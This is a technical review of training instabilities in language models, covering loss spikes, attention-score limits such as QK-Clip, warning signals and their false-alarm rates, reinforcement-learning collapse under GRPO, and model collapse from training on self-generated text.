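Google ran into this problem in 2022 while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the team saw roughly 20 loss spikes. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data, and the spike did not return. The skipped batches were harmful only in combination with a particular state of the weights and the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) points out that the spikes did not recur when the team fed the same batches to the model from other checkpoints.

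K2-Horizon's logs fit this explanation and show how a recent checkpoint can preserve the state that caused a loss spike. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed repeatedly from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within four steps. After the team went back to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike. New spikes appeared a few hundred steps later, and the run restarted more than forty times from one checkpoint before rolling back to an earlier one got it past them.

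That state includes the optimizer's memory of past gradients. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's update by a running average of that weight's recent gradient sizes. In *COPUS*, the learning rate (the step size) rose as soon as the batch size increased, but the running average still reflected the old gradients. The updates were therefore too large for a few steps, and the loss spiked until the average caught up.

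Spikes can also come from the overshooting described earlier, which starts when the step size times the curvature passes 2. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a two-weight model. Its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, and the curvature across its valley of minima is w₁² + w₂². Suppose training starts at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.35 with a step size of 0.3. The loss is only 0.001, but the curvature is 9.1, so the step size times the curvature is 2.7. The loss roughly triples at each of the first few steps and peaks at 1.95 after eight. It falls to 0.01 after ten because the overshoot has moved the weights to a flatter part of the valley, where the curvature is 3.

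This example gives very little warning. At the noise level of K2-Horizon's largest model, a rise in loss counts as a spike once it reaches about 0.06. The two-weight model reaches that threshold on its fourth step, halfway to the peak.

Nobody knows whether spikes in large runs work this way. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists the question as an open problem and mentions growing attention scores and the behaviour of Adam at scale among the other proposed causes. A faulty chip that corrupts the arithmetic can also cause a spike.

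### A forecast from small models

Researchers have used attention scores to predict one kind of failure before a run began. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models of several sizes at several learning rates and recorded the largest attention score in the first layer after 2,000 steps. Every run with a score above 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve of score against model size. At a rate of 0.01, the curve predicted a score above 10,000 for a model with 4.8 billion parameters. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its score was close to the prediction.

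They also tested whether high scores cause the damage or only accompany it. In a small network, they forced the scores to a chosen size. The loss got worse when the scores reached around 1,000, and at 10,000 the network did worse than one with no attention layers.

This is good evidence, though it rests on a single forecast. It covers only slow divergence, not sudden spikes, in models that lack a common safeguard that rescales queries and keys before computing the score. Readings taken much before step 2,000 were uninformative, and by much later the unstable runs had long since diverged.

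The same approach revealed a problem that few people had noticed. As models grew, their typical gradient shrank towards 10⁻⁸, the size of a constant that Adam adds to the denominator of its updates. At that point the constant makes the updates too small. Wortsman and colleagues lowered the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ in a 4.8-billion-parameter model, and the loss improved.

### Kimi K2 and QK-Clip

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used attention scores to control a training run in progress. Its model Kimi K2, which is unrelated to K2-Horizon, has about a trillion parameters. The company trained it with Muon, an optimizer that gets more out of each token than Adam but is more prone to runaway attention scores. In a trial run with a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), scores that high usually bring loss spikes and occasionally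 divergence.

The cause is visible in the formula. For tokens i and j, with activations xᵢ and xⱼ, the score is

S = (xᵢW_q) · (xⱼW_k) / √d

where W_q and W_k are the query and key weights and d is the length of each query and key. The network rescales the activations before this step, so they can't grow without limit, and lasting growth has to come from the weights. It also compounds, because the score quadruples when both matrices double. The team's hypothesis about Muon is that it pushes equally hard in every direction of a weight matrix, whereas Adam concentrates on a few. Muon's updates are therefore more likely to line up with directions that are already large and enlarge them further.

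QK-Clip acts on the weights directly. After each update, it takes the largest score S_h that each head produced on the current batch and compares it with a threshold τ. If S_h is above τ, it computes

γ = τ / S_h

and multiplies both W_q and W_k for that head by √γ. With τ = 100 and a score of 400, γ is 0.25, so each matrix shrinks by half and the same tokens would now score 100. Heads below the threshold are left alone. Kimi K2 needs a slightly different version, because all the heads in a layer share one part of the key, which carries information about word order. QK-Clip doesn't touch that part and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ instead.

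Moonshot set the threshold τ to 100. During the first 70,000 steps, about 500 of the model's 3,904 attention heads (12.7%) passed it at least once. The largest score stayed at the cap until about 30% of the way through training, then fell on its own, so QK-Clip stopped acting. The published loss curve is unsmoothed and shows no spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens, though it omits the very beginning of training.

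QK-Clip works well partly because its false alarms do little harm. In a small test with a much stricter threshold of 30, it made a negligible difference to the loss. Moonshot therefore didn't have to find out which of the 500 heads would have caused trouble, or how far in advance the scores could have been used to predict a spike. Moonshot didn't train a second Kimi K2 without QK-Clip, so it is unclear how many spikes QK-Clip prevented, but the trial run and the known mechanism make it likely that it prevented some.

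The developers of Motif 3 adopted QK-Clip with the same threshold and raised it to 200 for training on long documents. But *Musec* (2026) shows that attention scores are not the only cause of instability. In its tests on small models, Muon with QK-Clip was steadier than Muon alone but still oscillated at a high learning rate. At the highest rate, it failed to converge in two of three model configurations.

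### Precursors found afterwards

When the cause is unknown, researchers can search old logs for anything that changed before the loss did. *K2-Horizon* does this for the gradient norm, comparing steps before a spike with healthy steps. When the norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation higher (on a log scale), the odds of a spike starting were 1.9 times as high in the first phase of training and 1.8 times as high in the second. Rises 11 to 100 steps before a spike had no measurable predictive value. Spikes were rare, at about one per 2,500 steps on the path the team kept in the first phase, so even a rise of three standard deviations would increase the chance of a spike at the next step only from 0.04% to about 0.3%. The team suspects that the rise in the last ten steps is part of the spike itself and doesn't treat it as a warning.

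Combining several measurements might work better. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, tried this on GPT-2 language models with 124 million to 774 million parameters. They used a separate recurrent network to compress the losses, gradients and optimizer statistics into a few numbers, called the meta-state. The network had learned from undisturbed runs, so a large deviation meant that training no longer looked normal. They injected faults 20–40% of the way through training, including jumps in the learning rate, noise in the weights, corrupted tokens and distorted gradients. They also tested reinforcement learning, where a single jump in the learning rate permanently wrecked one method's training.

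Zhang and colleagues report that the meta-state deviated before performance collapsed, and give these averages for three faults:

| Injected fault | Recovery time (steps) | Meta-state deviation | Spike intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate jump | no delay | 3.22 | 5.01 |
| Noise in the weights | no delay | 3.60 | 6.98 |
| Flipped gradients | 113 | 8.35 | 219.30 |

The most damaging fault produced the largest deviation, but one would expect that whether the deviation or the damage came first. The recovery time of 113 steps is also puzzling, because it implies that performance returned to its earlier level, yet the paper defines a collapse as a failure to recover. The agreement between gradients from different batches, which is one of the meta-state's inputs, dropped immediately after each injection. The meta-state may therefore have detected only the injected fault, and an ordinary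 run may have no such fault.

The larger limitation, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they found the order of events by looking back from known collapses "rather than by forecasting future failure during training". Such a study can show how often the signal came before a collapse, but it can't give the signal's precision because it leaves out cases where the signal appeared and no collapse followed.

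Searching past runs also makes it easy to find a precursor by chance. Suppose an engineer logs 20 unrelated quantities, each with a 5% chance of looking unusual in any given stretch of training. The chance that at least one looks unusual just before a collapse is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the engineer then picks that quantity as the precursor, its graph will look convincing, but an alarm based on it will be useless. Engineers can avoid this by settling on the signal and its threshold before testing them on new runs.

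### A forecast with its false alarms

In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) ran such a test on a small transformer learning to add numbers modulo 97. They chose their rules and thresholds on one set of runs, allowing at most two false alarms per 10,000 updates, and then applied them unchanged to 16 new runs with 23 spikes. A warning counted if it came in the 500 updates before a spike.

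Their own measure estimates how many independent quantities it would take to describe the recent movements of the loss. It gave warning of 22 of the 23 spikes, while a simpler measure, roughness, gave warning of all of them. Roughness is the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in the logarithm of the loss, divided by the standard deviation of that logarithm, and the alarm goes off when it is low. It is closely related to the signal from the drone experiments, since it is approximately √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the lag-1 autocorrelation. Low roughness therefore means high autocorrelation, although a steady downward trend in the loss would also lower roughness.

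Both rules gave 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates, slightly over the limit. That is about 23 false alarms in the test runs, one for every spike, so about half the warnings were real. At the same rate, a run as long as K2-Horizon's largest would have about 110 false alarms. This would be tolerable if each alarm only triggered an extra checkpoint. If each one sent the run back 250 steps, the false alarms alone would waste about 6% of the training.

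These rates may not carry over to large language models. The largest attention score was very useful for Kimi K2 but gave warning of only 4 of the 23 spikes here, probably because these spikes had a different cause. They are slingshots, which *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* attributes to rounding errors in computing the gradient of the loss. The paper also cites experiments that found no slingshots when training GPT-style language models. K2-Horizon's developers have published their training logs, so anyone could test the roughness rule on spikes in a large run.

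### Smooth training, degenerate text

These signals all detect trouble in the loss, but a model can fail even when its loss looks normal. In *Stability as a Liability*, Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added a controller to training that holds a model's internal output statistics steady, and gradually increased its strength. Very common words made up 22–28% of the generated text without the controller, 56–68% at a moderate setting, and 100% at the strongest. The training loss converged smoothly at every setting, so an engineer watching it for spikes would have missed the failure. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, did rise.

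The experiment shows that a smooth loss curve can hide a ruined model, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens, because the controller caused the damage. Meng and colleagues also offer a proof that stable training leads to collapse in general. But the proof shows that a model's output concentrates on the text in its training data, so the output can be as varied as that text. It doesn't explain why common words took over in the experiment. Kimi K2 is also a counterexample to the general claim, since it trained without spikes and did well on a wide range of tests.

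Engineers can catch this kind of failure by having the model generate text at each checkpoint and measuring how varied it is. K2-Horizon's developers found that their small models tended to fall into repetitive loops after extensive training on long tasks, and collected examples of the loops to train the models to avoid them.

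## Reinforcement learning runs that collapse

After pre-training, developers usually train a language model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The model's attempts are its training data, so if the model gets worse, its training data does too.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a widely used method with four steps:

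1. The model makes several attempts at the same task. These form a group.
2. The scoring program gives each attempt a reward, R.
3. The training software turns each reward into an advantage, A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. It raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. A limit called clipping restrains how far one update can move a token's probability.

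If one of four attempts earns a reward of 10 and the others earn 0, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 5. The success gets an advantage of 1.5 and each failure gets −0.5. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Researchers use "collapse" for two outcomes of reinforcement learning. In entropy collapse, the model becomes nearly certain of every token, its attempts at a task become almost identical, and its score stops improving. In the more serious kind, the model's success rate falls far below its peak and doesn't recover while training continues unchanged. Here, "collapse" means the second outcome, and entropy matters as a possible warning of it.

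### Agents that became predictable

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes this kind of collapse in detail. The title refers to a puzzle about the theory that brains try to minimise surprise. If they do, why doesn't an animal stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens? Wang's agents did something similar to staying in the room.

The agents were Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their main task was ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has 50 moves to finish a household chore. Success earned 10 and failure earned 0. Because successes are rare early on, Wang added a small reward for predicting the next observation, such as where the agent would be and whether it would see any objects. If Φₜ is the accuracy of the prediction at step t, from 0 to 1, the added reward is

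λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.1.

Over an episode, these rewards add up to λ times the change from the first accuracy to the last. The total can't exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success, so adding them looks harmless.

All eleven runs that kept this reward under GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed, both in ALFWorld and in a shopping simulator. In the main 4B run, the success rate rose to 34% at step 25, began to fall at about step 45 and reached zero at step 85. By the end, the agent made perfect predictions but used all 50 moves without finishing any chores.

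Wang also replayed a collapsed 1.7B agent beside a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, against 4.6 for the healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, against 21%. But only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, against 17.3% for the healthy agent, so an operator who checked only for invalid actions would have preferred the collapsed one.

### Why a smaller reward made no difference

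The cause is the division in step 3. Suppose every attempt in a group fails. Attempt i then earns Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ, where C is the reward they all share and sᵢ is the attempt's total gain in prediction accuracy. The group mean is C + λs̄ and the standard deviation is λσ, where s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gains. The advantage is therefore

Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσ + ε) ≈ (sᵢ − s̄) / σ.

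The coefficient λ cancels, so gains of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give advantages of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16 whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. The failed attempt with the best predictions is reinforced almost as strongly as the lone success in the earlier example.

The push was even stronger in the experiments because Wang's software pooled the rewards for every step of every attempt, up to 200 values, which raises the largest possible advantage from 1.5 to about 14. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9. The formula also leaves out a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, so the result holds in this form only while the prediction rewards vary more than the penalties. Wang didn't log how much the rewards and penalties each contributed, but runs with the penalty and no prediction reward stayed healthy.

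As the agent becomes more predictable, more groups fail entirely, and more of the updates reward only predictability, which makes the agent more predictable still. In one run, the share of groups in which every attempt failed rose from a little over half to 100%, while in healthy runs it fell to about 25%.

Wang tested the explanation by changing one ingredient at a time:

| 4B agent in ALFWorld | Success at the end of training |
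|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, λ = 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, λ = 0.03 | 0.0% |
| Prediction reward, λ = 0.01 | 1.0% |
| λ = 0.1, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| λ = 0.1, leaving out groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% |

Removing only the division raised success from 1.0% to 51.6%. Most of these settings had a single run, so small differences mean little, but this one is far too large to be noise. A separate test on 140 games gave 0.7% with the division and 52.9% without it. Even when the prediction reward was safe, the agent did just as well without it.

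### A warning rule and its record

Wang's rule gives a warning when entropy has declined, prediction accuracy is at least 0.95, and episode length is at least 95% of the maximum. An agent that meets all three conditions has become more certain and predicts well, but uses nearly all its moves.

Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and froze them before applying the rule to 14 other runs, which guards against hindsight. The rule flagged all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and raised one alarm in the 11 healthy runs. That alarm may have been partly right, because the agent later scored 38.6% on the 140-game test, compared with an average of 44.1% for ordinary training.

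With only three collapses, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 29% to 100%, because a rule that catches 29% of collapses would catch all three 2.5% of the time. The false alarm rate is one in eleven, or 9%, but its interval extends to about 41%.

These limits make a large difference to anyone responding to the alarms. If one run in ten collapses, 55% of alarms would be real with a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. Only 7% would be real with a detection rate of 29% and a false-alarm rate of 41%. To show a detection rate of at least 90%, the rule would have to detect 36 out of 36 collapses. To show a false-alarm rate below 5%, it would have to raise no false alarms in 72 healthy runs.

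The 14 runs also weren't a random sample of training runs. The three collapses were variations on one recipe, with the same model and game, and two of the healthy runs helped inspire the rule. Without those two, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises to 48%. Wang never scored the rule on five more runs that collapsed after the evaluation date. If it had caught all eight collapses, the lower limit on the detection rate would have risen to 63%, but one of the five failed from the start, leaving no time for a warning.

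The rule can't detect collapses that don't push episodes to the maximum length. Two 8B runs collapsed this way when Wang taught the predictions as a separate exercise instead of rewarding them. The accuracy condition also limits the rule to agents that make predictions. A similar rule for another reward would need its own measure of how fully the agent had learned the rewarded behaviour.

### After the turn

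Nothing Wang tried revived a collapsed agent. One run continued for 120 steps after its collapse without recovering. In another, Wang gradually reduced λ to zero, but the agent still collapsed. In a third, Wang removed the division 70 steps after success first reached zero, and the agent scored 0% in eleven tests over the next 50 steps. Removing the division from the start had prevented the collapse, but by then every attempt failed and every prediction was right, so the agent could no longer learn the task from differences between attempts.

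Wang concludes that the damage becomes irreversible when success starts its steady decline. When Wang withdrew the prediction reward earlier, while success was still rising, the agent finished at 40.1%. To repair the run and continue it, an operator therefore needs an alarm before the decline starts.

According to Wang, the three signs appear together 15 to 30 steps before the turn. But the lead times of 73, 53 and 13 steps are measured to a later point, when success settles near zero. In the main 4B run, success reached zero about 40 steps after the turn. If the run with the 13-step warning followed a similar course, its alarm came after the turn.

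The turn may not be the point of no return. Wang didn't try removing the division after the turn but before the complete loss of success. The gradual reduction of λ spanned the turn, but the algebra above implies that reducing λ has almost no effect until it is close to zero. An operator could also reload a checkpoint from before the turn and remove the division. Even if the alarm came late, the operator would then lose only the training done since that checkpoint. Each step took roughly seven to ten minutes, so even 13 steps would give an operator about two hours to stop the run.

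### What entropy predicts

Entropy is the most familiar warning reading in reinforcement learning, and it does predict something. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple law to runs in which nothing held entropy up:

R = −a·eᴴ + b

Here R is the test score, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. Suppose a model scores 30% when its entropy is 0.6 and 40% when it is 0.3. Solving for the constants gives a = 0.21 and b = 0.69. At zero entropy the score would be b − a, or about 47%, so the engineer can estimate the run's maximum score well before the run reaches it.

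Cui and colleagues tested eleven open models from four families. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. Entropy fell because training usually reinforces tokens the model already favoured, which narrows its choices. Rewarding an unlikely token that worked would widen them, but this happens less often.

The law predicts that the score will peak and level off as entropy runs out, not that it will fall to zero. If anything, it makes low entropy a sign of success, whereas an alarm would need to treat it as a warning. The plateau can still be worth avoiding. Cui and colleagues restricted updates on the tokens that narrow the model's choices most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the method for users of the verl training library, the better of two versions raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average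 score on seven mathematics tests from 45.8 to 52.2, but a 7B model's only from 38.6 to 40.6. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, adds that the other version, Clip-Cov, slows collapses but doesn't prevent all of them.

Wang found three healthy cases in which monitoring entropy alone would have raised a false alarm. Entropy dipped to 0.095 in the agent without the division while that agent was winning. It fell to 0.094 in an agent whose predictions were getting worse, which meant the agent wasn't heading for the dark room. In the third case, entropy fell to 0.04 just before success jumped from 28% to 59%. Monitoring entropy can also miss a collapse that has already happened. After the agents collapsed, their entropy climbed back to between 0.39 and 0.52 while success stayed at zero.

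Some changes in entropy have little to do with how well the model is learning. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that clipping itself raises or lowers entropy, depending on which limit applies. High entropy isn't always good. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), mathematics scores fell both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too much.

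Token entropy can rise while a model's strategies become less varied, because the model may settle on one way of solving a problem and still phrase it in many ways. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes a case where entropy over strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while entropy over tokens rose from 6.85 to 7.27. An engineer watching only token entropy would have thought that the model was exploring more. Models trained on their own text also lose entropy, even without a reward.

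### When two programs disagree about one model

Reinforcement learning runs can also collapse because of a mismatch between two programs. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one program generates the attempts quickly and another computes the updates. Both use the same weights and should give each token the same probability, but they add numbers in different orders, so rounding can make the probabilities differ.

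In BF16, the number format most developers use for training, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and so does adding another 0.003. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding. The resulting differences in probability are usually tiny, but Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

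The updates then use the wrong probabilities, and the errors can build up. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe four GRPO runs at ByteDance that learned steadily until their gradient norms suddenly exploded. The usual fixes didn't help, so the team suspected the mismatch.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that the mismatch can cause a collapse by itself. It introduces VeXact, a program that generates text with exactly the same probabilities as the training software. With an ordinary generator, a 30-billion-parameter model's reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact and everything else unchanged, the reward reached 0.753.

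Two other teams logged the mismatch itself. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compared number formats, while Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, looked for a signal that could trigger a remedy. The readings differ greatly in when they changed:

| Reading | Study | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between the two programs | Qi and colleagues | Grew before the collapse in runs that failed |
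| Mismatch between the two programs | Zhang and colleagues | Rose at about step 300, as accuracy collapsed |
| Average response length | Zhang and colleagues | Roughly tripled near step 110, about 190 steps before the collapse |
| Change in the model's probabilities, measured only in the training software | VeXact study | Stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 |
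| Gradient norm | VeXact study | Spiked after reward had begun to fall |

The reading stayed flat because it compared the training software's new probabilities with that same software's old ones, which left out the generator's probabilities. When the VeXact team used the generator's old probabilities instead, the reading rose noticeably. A monitor for this fault has to take measurements from both programs.

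The team also checked whether each update moved tokens in the intended direction. In the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics problems, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way, compared with none when using VeXact. This check can reveal the fault almost immediately, but it can't show whether or when the run will collapse.

Qi and colleagues call the growing mismatch a "potential early-warning signal", and their evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The mismatch stayed bounded in their stable runs, but they didn't set a threshold or count false alarms. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues logged, it rose too late to be a warning.

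Response length is the best-tested of these signals, because Zhang and colleagues acted on it. Longer responses give small errors more room to accumulate, and the team's upper bound on gradient error grows with the square of the length. After the surge in length at step 110, they tried repeatedly halving the learning rate. Starting at step 125 or 204 kept the run stable, but starting at step 250 only delayed the collapse. Without the halving, accuracy didn't collapse until about step 300, so an alarm 50 steps before that would have been too late for this method to prevent it.

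A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, with a surge at step 90. Both models would probably have collapsed without intervention, so the experiments can't show how often responses lengthen in runs that would have stayed stable. Such lengthening could be common, since models often write longer answers as they learn to reason. A false alarm would do little harm, though, because lowering the learning rate early barely reduced the final scores.

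The teams disagree about whether a more precise number format solves the problem. Qi and colleagues switched from BF16 to FP16, which shrank the mismatch about 24-fold and kept training stable in all their comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also tried FP16, but their run still collapsed until they lowered the learning rate. Until that is settled, developers can keep measuring the mismatch. *Training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for the training framework Swift, describes a setting that logs it without changing the training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) instead removed much of the cause by using one program and one set of weights for both training and inference.

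## Models trained on their own output

A language model can also learn from its own text with no reward to separate good attempts from bad ones. Developers do this on purpose when they have a model write training data, and by accident when they collect web pages that earlier models wrote. Each round of writing text and training on it is called a generation.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as the damage that builds up over generations of models, each trained on output from the one before. Early on, a model loses the rare cases in the original data. Later, its output has little variety and barely resembles that data.

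### Why rare cases vanish first

Chance alone can cause collapse, even in a model that copies its training data perfectly. Suppose each generation learns the exact frequencies in 1,000 items sampled from the previous generation. An item with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the sample. Its frequency is then zero, so no later generation can produce it. An item with a probability of 1 in 100 will almost certainly appear, but its frequency drifts slightly with each generation and may eventually reach zero too, and items keep disappearing this way until only one remains.

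Shumailov and colleagues trained the language model OPT-125m on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on a dataset of the same size generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

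### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further by keeping all the earlier training data. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss on test stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added the new stories to the old ones.

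In a simple linear model trained repeatedly on its own output, error grows without limit if new data replace old data, because every generation adds the same amount. If data accumulate instead, the newest batch is only 1/i of the data at generation i, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/i². The total error then stays below 1.65 times the first generation's error, however many generations follow, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 1.65. Even with accumulated data, though, error rose slowly in a model that generated faces, and details such as glasses disappeared.

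Researchers disagree about what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other didn't because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models that train on a growing mix of real and synthetic data to lose some rare cases but not to fail catastrophically. They also cite Dohmatob and colleagues, who take the stricter view that mixing can't generally prevent degradation unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

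### Two readings on a fixed set of prompts

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) looked for warning signs of collapse inside the model. Zhang trained a small transformer on TinyStories and then on its own stories, whose planned share of the training data rose by 25 percentage points each generation until, from generation 4 onwards, the model trained only on its own output. At each generation, Zhang ran the model on the same 2,000 prompts and took two measurements.

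Anchor entropy is the average entropy of the model's predictions on those prompts. Representation drift is the distance that the model's activations have moved since the previous generation:

S = |z_g − z_{g−1}|² / |z_{g−1}|²

Here z_g is the next-to-last layer's activations at generation g, averaged over all the prompts. Zhang smooths S over several generations and treats a fall in either measurement as a bad sign. Low drift is ambiguous by itself, since a model that has finished learning also stops drifting.

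The warning fires when entropy first drops below half its starting value or, if the entropy reading is unclear, when drift contracts. A run has collapsed when its perplexity on real text rises above five times its lowest value so far and never falls back below that threshold. Perplexity is 20 if the model gives each actual next token a probability of 1 in 20, so lower is better. All five runs collapsed. The median warning came at generation 4 and the median collapse at generation 6.

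Zhang reports that the warning came before the collapse in all five runs, but the published quartiles are hard to reconcile with this. The upper quartile for the warning is generation 6, which in a sample of five normally means that the warning came at generation 6 or later in two runs. Both quartiles for the collapse are also 6, so at most one run collapsed after generation 6. The warning was therefore probably no earlier than the collapse in at least one run.

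An operator could have had the same median lead without measuring anything by reading the training schedule and raising an alarm at generation 4, the first with no real data.

### How the definition sets the lead time

Zhang repeated the experiment once with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The figures below are Zhang's, but the comparison of definitions that follows is this report's interpretation of them.

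| Generation | Entropy, no safeguard | Perplexity, no safeguard | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
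| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

The warning threshold is half the starting entropy, or 1.74, and the run with no safeguard crosses it at generation 4. If collapse means perplexity of five times its minimum of 23.0, or 115, it comes at generation 7, three generations after the warning. If collapse means twice the minimum, or 46, it comes at generation 4, the same generation as the warning. With the same model and signal, whether an operator has time to act depends on how large a rise in perplexity they can tolerate.

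Perplexity had already started to rise at generation 3, one generation before the entropy warning. This fits poorly with the idea of a silent phase, which Zhang describes as entropy below half its starting value while perplexity stays close to where it began. When entropy first fell below that threshold in this run, perplexity was already 62% above its starting value.

Only the healthy run, which used 10% real data, fits the description. Its entropy fell to 1.69 at generation 2, when perplexity was only 6% above its starting value. The warning would have fired then, but the run never collapsed. Entropy recovered by itself, and perplexity ended slightly below where it started. A threshold of 40% instead of 50% would have separated the two runs, but it could only have been chosen with hindsight. A rule that fired on any rise in perplexity would also have given a false alarm at generation 2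 of the healthy run.

### Repairing the damage

A late warning may still be useful if the model is easy to repair. Zhang took saved copies from one TinyStories run and trained each for a short time on synthetic text with a little real data mixed in. The strongest treatment used a larger real share for more steps, which gave the model about 80 times as much real data as the weakest. The final perplexities were:

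| Copy saved at generation | 0.5% real, 400 steps | 2% real, 800 steps | 10% real, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

After the weakest treatment, the copy from generation 8 had more than twice the perplexity of the copy from generation 4, but after the strongest, the copy's generation made little difference. Whether a copy is beyond repair therefore depends on how strong a treatment is available.

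The table only partly supports Zhang's conclusion that recoverability weakens before the failure becomes visible. The copy from generation 4, the median time of the warning, recovered better than the one from generation 2 under all three treatments. The decline first appears at generation 6, which is also the median time of the collapse. The results come from a single run. The share of real data and the number of training steps also changed together, so the results can't show which one caused the recovery.

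### A shuffled schedule did as well

Zhang also built a regulator that acts on the entropy reading. It multiplies the planned share of synthetic data by (H/H₀)², where H is the latest entropy and H₀ the starting value, and keeps the multiplier between 0.2 and 1. If entropy falls to 60% of its starting value, the synthetic share falls to 36% of the plan. The regulator prevented collapse in all five runs, but so did every other way of cutting the synthetic share that Zhang tried. Only the planned schedule, with no cuts, led to collapse:

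| How Zhang set the synthetic share | Average share | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Planned schedule, no regulator | 89% | about 190 million |
| Entropy regulator | 27% | 11.9 |
| Randomly shuffled schedule | 29% | 11.6 |
| Fixed share | 50% | 13.7 |
| Fixed share | 27% | 10.9 |

The shuffled schedule made about the same cuts but ignored the model's current entropy. Its results varied more between runs but were as good on average. A fixed 27% share of synthetic data did slightly better than the regulator. The benefit therefore came from using less synthetic data, and the entropy reading added nothing measurable. These averages also imply that the regulated runs trained on about 73% real data, although Zhang presents the method as needing no continued access to real data beyond the fixed prompts.

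Zhang replies that the 27% was chosen with hindsight, by copying the regulator's own average, and that an operator couldn't have known it beforehand. This is fair, but anyone could have guessed a fixed share of 50%, which prevented every collapse and raised perplexity only slightly. Zhang also argues that an adaptive rule should do better when data quality changes during training, which is plausible, but Zhang hasn't tested it.

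### Entropy can move either way

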